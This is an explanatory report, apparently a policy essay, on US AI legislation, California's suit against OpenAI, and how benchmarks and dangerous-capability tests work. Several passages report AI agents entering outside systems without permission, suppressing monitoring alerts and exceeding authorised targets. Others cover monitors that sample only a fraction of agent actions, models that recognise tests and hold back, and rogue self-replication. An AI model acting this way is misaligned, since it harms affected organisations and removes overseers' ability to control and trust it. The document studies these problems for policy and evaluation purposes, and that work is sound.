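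Trahan adopted something like this in revisions she outlined on 19 November, which would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The original bill, which its sponsors aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, would have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Her revised version would override only weaker state laws, although Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are weaker.

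The industry wants one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, called for a harmonised national approach, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended the states as places to try out different methods. Since nobody yet knows which kind of audit works, there is a good case for trying several, and a single national rule could end Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

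The FRONTIER Act had not passed by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill that has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced. OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would cover, supports its central idea of mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

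MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one rival bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer could generally release it only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such access is currently voluntary under an executive order from June.

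The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would not have applied to the break-in, which met neither condition.

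### The White House Accord and its auditor clause

Six companies have accepted outside auditing in principle. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

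The external-auditor clause, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has an outside auditor assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its monitors to review 5% of what its agents do, and they do so, the auditor should report success, even if a dangerous agent could easily hide in the other 95%.

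The clause also sets no timetable or level of access and does not require publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. A signatory could hire a sympathetic firm for a week, send the report to its own directors and truthfully claim to have complied.

Still, the clause gives journalists, investors and legislators grounds to ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor found. It might also have some indirect legal force. If a company advertised its commitment to outside audits and never arranged one, a state could argue that it had misled the public. California already makes a similar argument about OpenAI's safety assurances, though no court has ruled on it. The signatories also agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Associated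 Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that supporters of regulation consider it too risky to leave the matter to the companies until then.

### Technical standards for testing

The signatories also promised to meet and establish common standards. An organisation can pass or fail such a standard. Under the existing ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a certifier can check whether an organisation manages its AI work as the standard specifies, and grant or refuse a certificate. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the certificate shows that it has a working process, not that its models are safe.

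Newer drafts deal with testing itself. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has outlined a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In the outline, evaluation means determining how far something meets a set of criteria, and testing is one tightly specified way to do it. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, a hospital chatbot could pass verification by meeting every requirement in its contract, but fail validation because nurses need answers faster than the contract specified.

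NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) offers a framework for choosing test methods but prescribes none, because the field is changing too fast. NIST also acknowledges that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria, and that many results will be probabilities that hold only for a limited time. It plans to hand the text to a private-sector committee, which may propose it to the international bodies ISO and IEC. After the handover, NIST will have no more influence over the standard than a typical contributor.

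*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, gives more practical advice to outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then choose a test that fits, inspect its questions and check whether it is too easy for current models. Next they settle the procedure, including how to word the questions and score the answers, and compare the automatic scores with human judgements on a sample. They should record every change they make.

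An evaluator couldn't use any of this to decide whether a model that solves 62% of a set of hacking tasks is too dangerous, because the network expressly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of what models tend to do, and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker. For agents, it mostly refers evaluators to other guides. Much of the evidence METR used to judge companies' internal agents falls into these gaps. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which outsiders evaluate a model, similarly covers how people carry out the work, not how much risk is acceptable.

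Once a threshold exists, the test procedure can still decide whether a model passes. Suppose a law prohibited the release of any model that solves more than half of those hacking tasks. A developer that gave its model one attempt at each task might report 40%, while an outside evaluator who allowed ten attempts might find 65%. Both would have tested the same model honestly, but the law would block its release only under the evaluator's procedure. The network recommends scoring every model identically but gives evaluators more freedom in how they prompt each one, since a model may need particular instructions to show its full ability. A legislature that adopted a numerical limit would also have to specify the number of attempts and how much effort evaluators should make.

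### Can a developer move its own bar?

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and most follow an "if-then" pattern. For example, if tests suggest that a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must have stronger filters and better protection for the model's weights before releasing it. The developer defines the ability, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. Critics object that the developer can also rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

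From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on a published safety roadmap and on risk reports, which are periodic public assessments of the catastrophic risks from the company's systems.

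Anthropic replied that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it argued, the least careful would determine how fast the field moves, and those who stopped would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

This is a serious argument, since a promise that mainly helped a reckless rival would be a poor safeguard. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the original promise in 2023, and it presumably knew that keeping the promise might put it at a disadvantage. A commitment that lapses when a competitor is close also protects people least when competition is strongest, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it added a clause to its framework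 that let it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's rewritten policy is easier to check than the old one because it gives outsiders more to examine. METR's review of the company's risk report, for example, depended on Anthropic publishing one. But the new policy requires less of the company when a check finds a problem.

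SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not prevent the developer from weakening its standards. The developer is legally required to follow only the latest version. An auditor can partly make up for this by keeping the old versions and reporting whether a model that passes the current rules would have passed the previous ones.

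### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can judge a developer's safety practice even where no specific rule covers it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his complaint calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

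IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two claims. Bonta alleges under the state's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighed the social value of testing unsafely. No court has ruled on either claim.

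Both claims rely on general law that is much older than frontier AI. SB 53 may have been less useful to Bonta, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any injury from the break-in. General law applies to harms that legislators did not foresee when they wrote a specialised statute, but it has no threshold that a developer could have looked up in advance. The judge would have to decide what counted as adequate testing in July 2026, when no accepted standard existed.

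OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But common practice is not a complete defence in American negligence law. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, even though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. Bonta's claims are not for negligence, but a judge who has to weigh harm against social value may find the same reasoning persuasive.

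The financial penalty could be small. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and he refers to 80 known incidents. If the court treated each incident as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, though the court might count differently. Bonta also asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and those requests probably matter more.

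OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, and the complaint also cites the company's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude it is safer to write less down. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment, would reduce that temptation, but it can't make a company look for incidents it would prefer not to find.

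### Process standards against outcome standards

Most of these criteria are process standards, which a developer meets by doing something, such as testing its models, publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. An outcome standard instead specifies the result. Examples include the ban on unreasonable risk that was deleted from RAISE and the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. California is asking a court to apply an outcome standard after the fact.

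Process standards are easier to check and fairer to developers, who can know in advance whether they comply. But a developer can easily meet them with an unsafe system, and they go out of date. Fathom argues that legislators will fail if they try to write perfect, fixed rules, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. It proposes one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and would let competing verifiers improve their methods. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

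That would work well for frequent harms. If customers of the systems one verifier approved lost money to fraud twice as often as everyone else, the government would soon notice. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the acceptable risk were 1 in 1,000 per developer per year, and a verifier wrongly approved ten developers whose true risk was 1 in 100. If the risks were independent, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in one year, and about a 60% chance of none in five. The government would therefore mostly have to judge verifiers by their process, meaning the quality of their reasoning and testing.

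Regulators could instead set outcome standards for smaller failures that often come before large ones, as unauthorised internet access did at OpenAI. A rule could require a developer to detect and stop, within, say, an hour, any agent that reaches an outside network without permission. Auditors could check this with unannounced drills in which they play the part of the agent, as METR's researcher did inside Anthropic. They would then not have to wait for a real break-in or rely on the company's own count of incidents.

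## What do benchmark scores show about general quality?

When a developer claims that its new model is better than the last one, the main evidence is usually a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A score depends on the model, but also on who chose the tasks, what software connected the model to them, and how that software graded the answers.

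### How a coding benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was long the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The tasks come from 12 public software projects, and each is based on a real problem report that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two groups of automatic tests grade the result. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the second checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it solves a task only if its fix passes all of them. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

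The test harness is the software that connects the model to the tasks. It gives the model its instructions, lets it run commands and records what it does. Whoever sets up the harness decides how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work and how much of its earlier work it can still access.

Error can enter a benchmark score at every step. The chosen tasks may not represent the work people care about. For example, repairs to 12 well-known software projects are weak evidence about designing a payment system from scratch. A model may fail because the harness deleted its notes. The grading tests may reject good answers or accept bad ones. Scores also vary by chance because any set of tasks is a sample from a much larger pool. If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. On 43 tasks it would be about 12 points, which is more than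 the gap between many rival models.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific detail that the problem description didn't mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered additional work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one task came from a change that fixed three problems, and the tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one.

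The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. This upper limit is approximate, since OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed, but it suggests that the benchmark could measure almost no further progress.

Some models could exceed such a ceiling because they had been trained on the answers, a problem known as contamination. The 12 projects are public, so their code and repairs end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a specific new setting, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the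 exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. Memorization could therefore explain the gain, though some of the passes may have been good guesses.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, human engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently checked the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI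 also counts a task as broken when its tests are weak enough for unfinished work to pass.

A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high if about 30% of the tasks are broken. Weak tests explain part of it, and the engineers saw them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. About 25% of the tasks have other faults that should block a correct solution, which should limit scores to about 75%. If those figures are right, the best model passed some tasks by guessing or remembering requirements it had not been given.

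Whether a benchmark score is too high or too low matters when someone has to act on it. A buyer should worry most about weak tests and leaked answers, which make a model look more able than it is. A regulator checking for a dangerous skill should worry at least as much about tests that are too strict, which can hide the skill.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of its hardest problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The best model had scored about 5% on the original Tier 4 set in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed a score of 98% for its new flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems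 score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

Keeping tasks secret prevents leaks but stops outsiders from finding mistakes. The LessWrong contributor could audit SWE-bench Pro only because its tasks were open to inspection. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the tasks privately and let qualified auditors inspect them, though that body would have to be trustworthy.

### One model, two scores

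The harness can affect a benchmark score as much as the tasks do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, used a plain harness so that every company's models would face the same conditions.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%.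 OpenAI obviously prefers the higher figure, but its case is reasonable because its own products use the same two settings.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. Those two scores came from different reasoning settings. With reasoning at the maximum in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred harness, far above its best score in the standard one.

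Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. That is still an eightfold rise in two months, but the mixed comparison makes it look almost thirteenfold.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the other better shows what customers or criminals can do with the model when they have good software. An assessor who reports only one score should at least name the harness and the reasoning setting. It also helps to check the test setup first, as the Center for AI Safety did in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported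 for GPT-5.4.

### The mathematics of a combined index

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that no single one can track progress for long. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because any test hard enough for the newer model is too hard for the older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to put such models on one scale. Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

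The method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts the model's score as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the S-shaped curve from educational testing, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A steep slope means the score rises from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability, as happens when the tasks are about equally hard.

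Nobody observes C, D or α directly. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated the values that best reproduced them. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks, and this overlap links models that were never tested on the same one. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch's published index rescales the results to make the numbers easier to read.

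On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a harder, hypothetical test has difficulty 2.5 and slope 4. A new model, Cedar, has taken only that test and scored 80%. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x is 1.39, Cedar's capability is 2.5 + 1.39/4 = 2.85. The formula can now predict Cedar's score on WinoGrande.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
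| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |
| Cedar | 2.85 | 95% | 80% |

GPT-5 and Cedar differ by 15 points on the hard test but by about 1 point on WinoGrande, where chance could easily hide the difference. The lower end of the curve causes a similar problem. If every model scores close to 0% on a new benchmark, the data can't show whether the benchmark is slightly or vastly too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

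### What a single ability can and cannot represent

The index is useful because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation in results. It also predicted the length of tasks models could complete, measured in human working time, better than most individual benchmarks did. A regulator can learn a lot from the index about roughly where a new model stands and which models deserve closer study.

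A single score can't show that a model is strong in some areas and weak in others. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index values predicted and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that a second factor, which its author named "Claudiness", explained much of what general capability did not. Models high in Claudiness are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

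The single factor also looks stronger than it is because each benchmark averages over many tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which collects benchmarks for AI agents, finds that one factor explains 67.1% of the variation between systems across whole benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Averaging removes real strengths and weaknesses along with random noise. An index may therefore predict a system's average on the next benchmark quite well and still not help a hospital predict which requests the system will get wrong. *AI Cartography* (2026) keeps more of the detail by modelling each system with one general ability and a further ability for each benchmark, but this requires results for individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish.

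The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. The index doesn't include speed, price or the tendency to stay within permissions.

Regulators might also use an index to detect when AI progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this on simulated data, and under realistic conditions it detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration, so an alarm should prompt an investigation but is not enough to justify a change in policy.

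### Why overall rankings are unstable

Some benchmark collections combine only rankings, not numerical scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They apply economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about voting.

Arrow's theorem implies that when there are at least three models and three tasks, no way of combining the rankings from each task, without other information, can satisfy four conditions one might want. No single task should determine the overall ranking by itself. If model A ranks above model B on every task, it should rank above B overall. The order of A and B should depend only on how those two rank against each other on each task, not on which other models were tested. And the method should work for any pattern of rankings.

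In practice the third condition usually fails. Many collections rank models by how often they beat other models, and an example from Zhang and Hardt shows how adding a model can then change the order of the others. Three models are tested on nine tasks. Four tasks rank them 1, 2, 3, another three rank them 2, 3, 1, and the last two rank them 3, 1, 2. Counting every pairwise win on every task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. Then a fourth model is added. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks, but model 1 beats it on only six. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although every task still ranks the original three models as before.

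Adding a model to a ranking can change the order of the others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models on world history questions by accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third, but it dropped to fifth when Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, was added. The paper reports similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

The theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, because they use more information than rankings. But their results depend on how widely each task spreads the scores, so replacing one test with an easier one can reverse the order of two models, as it did for Alder and Birch. Zhang and Hardt measured how easily such irrelevant changes could alter the order of models in 18 benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the best model varied from task to task, the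 less stable the overall ranking was. This trade-off between diversity and stability has been observed in existing benchmarks, but only the result about rankings has been proved, so a better design might avoid it.

Gordienko and colleagues show that a simple majority vote between criteria gives a consistent and stable ranking if the criteria have a certain structure. For example, it works if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each criterion, one model scores highest and the others score lower the further they are from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they checked. A regulator can test for the structure before publishing a league table. If it is missing, it would be more honest to publish the separate scores and let readers choose their own weights.

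### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

A perfectly graded and stable benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers claim it measures. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, is decent evidence of a model's ability to do school arithmetic. It is weaker evidence of "reasoning", because a model could fail by misreading a sentence or succeed by remembering a similar problem.

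Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest review of this question in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and ended with 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, its tasks, how they were scored and what its authors concluded.

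Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions, especially in safety, where benchmarks test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exam questions written for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well with other numbers. Only 16% of the papers used error margins or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

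The reviewers had to use their own judgement, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. These include some of the most influential, and they could be better or worse than the academic ones. Well-known benchmarks can have faults too, as the two SWE-bench sets did, though their heavy use gave people a reason to look for them.

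Two of the validity checks that Bean and colleagues describe are especially useful here. A test's scores should agree with scores from other tests that measure the same quality, but not too closely with scores from tests that measure a different one. If a new honesty test ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it may be measuring general knowledge instead of honesty.

### Do safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability?

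In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ran the second kind of check on safety benchmarks. They gave each model a capability score, using the single factor that best explained its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average.

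These are some of their results for 26 chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
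| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability or with the computing power used in training. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

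A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. Someone who follows medical advice from a chatbot is safer if it avoids common misconceptions, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the score isn't evidence that the developer did separate safety work, or that the model is better in ways that don't improve with capability. Ren and colleagues are also right that the weapons test resists safetywashing, because larger models do worse on it. However, a correlation of −87.5% means that an assessor could predict most of the ranking from general capability alone. With only 26 models, a correlation as weak as −31.4% could easily be due to chance.

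The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and later evidence is patchier. PropensityBench's results for forbidden tools had little to do with general capability. This fits the earlier pattern, in which scores on tests of moral knowledge tracked capability while scores on tests of behaviour did not. OpenAI has since built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra is also much more capable, so the difference between their results could reflect capability. But GPT-6.1 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and worse at staying within its limits, which suggests that staying within limits does not simply come with scale.

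OpenAI designed, ran and reported that test itself, and three models from one company can't settle a general question. A regulator could get better evidence with little extra work by adopting Ren and colleagues' main recommendation, that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. The calculation needs only the scores, but someone would have to repeat it for each generation of models, because a quality that is separate from capability today may not stay so. For example, some older tests that use deliberately misleading text were designed to expose a distinct weakness but later came to track general ability.

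### Why assessors should keep using benchmarks

Benchmarks cost less than most other evidence. ARC Prize's best runs of Astra cost $19,000 and $26,000, a small fraction of the price of even a limited audit. Ho and colleagues' index costs almost nothing because it reuses published scores and a computer can fit it in seconds. A regulator with a small budget could screen every major release with benchmarks and reserve detailed audits for the systems that stand out.

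Assessors can also repeat benchmark tests. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, the company and the organisation that disagreed could check each other's claims by running the same games with different settings and publishing the results. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. OpenAI also identified specific faults through its two coding audits, and withdrew a recommendation it had made to the whole industry.

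Scores can also contradict what a test's designers expected. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it tested about 500 members of the public and expected that AI systems would continue to need more actions than people to learn a new game. With OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize accepted that its prediction was wrong, but it still does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the world often has neither. To dismiss a benchmark score, a company has to point to a faulty task or setting, which other people can check, whereas it can dismiss a critic's impression of its model as a matter of taste.

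## How are dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour tested?

A general capability index can help a regulator decide which models to study closely, but it can't show whether a model could help a novice make a virus or could break into a company's network on its own. Evaluators test for those abilities separately. They can't let anyone attempt the real harm, so they measure something safer that resembles it and then have to judge how far the result applies to the real harm.

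### The steps of a dangerous-capability test

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who or what might cause a particular harm and how an AI system would contribute. For example, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. The threat model determines what to test and whom to recruit for the tests. If the worry is an untrained person working alone, an evaluator should recruit novices, though their results would show little about what a government laboratory could do with the same system.

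The evaluator then chooses a proxy task, which is harmless but needs similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices attempt the main laboratory stages of making a virus that causes no known disease and that researchers routinely use to carry genes into cells.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability during a test. It includes choosing the instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and a tool for condensing earlier work. Both older and newer models did substantially better, so scores from tests with small budgets may reflect the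 budget as much as the model's ability.

The result then needs a human baseline, such as the success rate of people without AI or the time a professional would take. A model that explains a dangerous procedure adds little risk if anyone could learn it as quickly from a search engine.

Finally, the evaluator compares the result with a threshold, which someone should set before the test. OpenAI used such a comparison to conclude that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which required stronger safeguards during development as well as after release. Setting a threshold is harder in biology because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts have not agreed on how much help for a novice is too much. Researchers can still choose their main outcome and statistical test in advance, but someone else has to decide what size of effect would justify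 restricting a model.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of budget, been given a broken tool, refused to help, or recognised the test and held back. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, meaning that the model can do at least this much under some conditions.

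In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. A newer version of Mythos later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version may have been more capable, so its success doesn't prove that the April model could have completed the attack. But it does show that the April result was not a safe basis for concluding that Mythos posed no threat to industrial systems.

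To argue that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to show that more effort wouldn't have changed the result, which is difficult when performance keeps rising with effort. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose by a roughly equal amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. If a model completes four more steps of an attack when its budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it should complete about four more at 100 million. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model would also fail for an attacker who can pay for 100 million.

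### A randomised trial with novices

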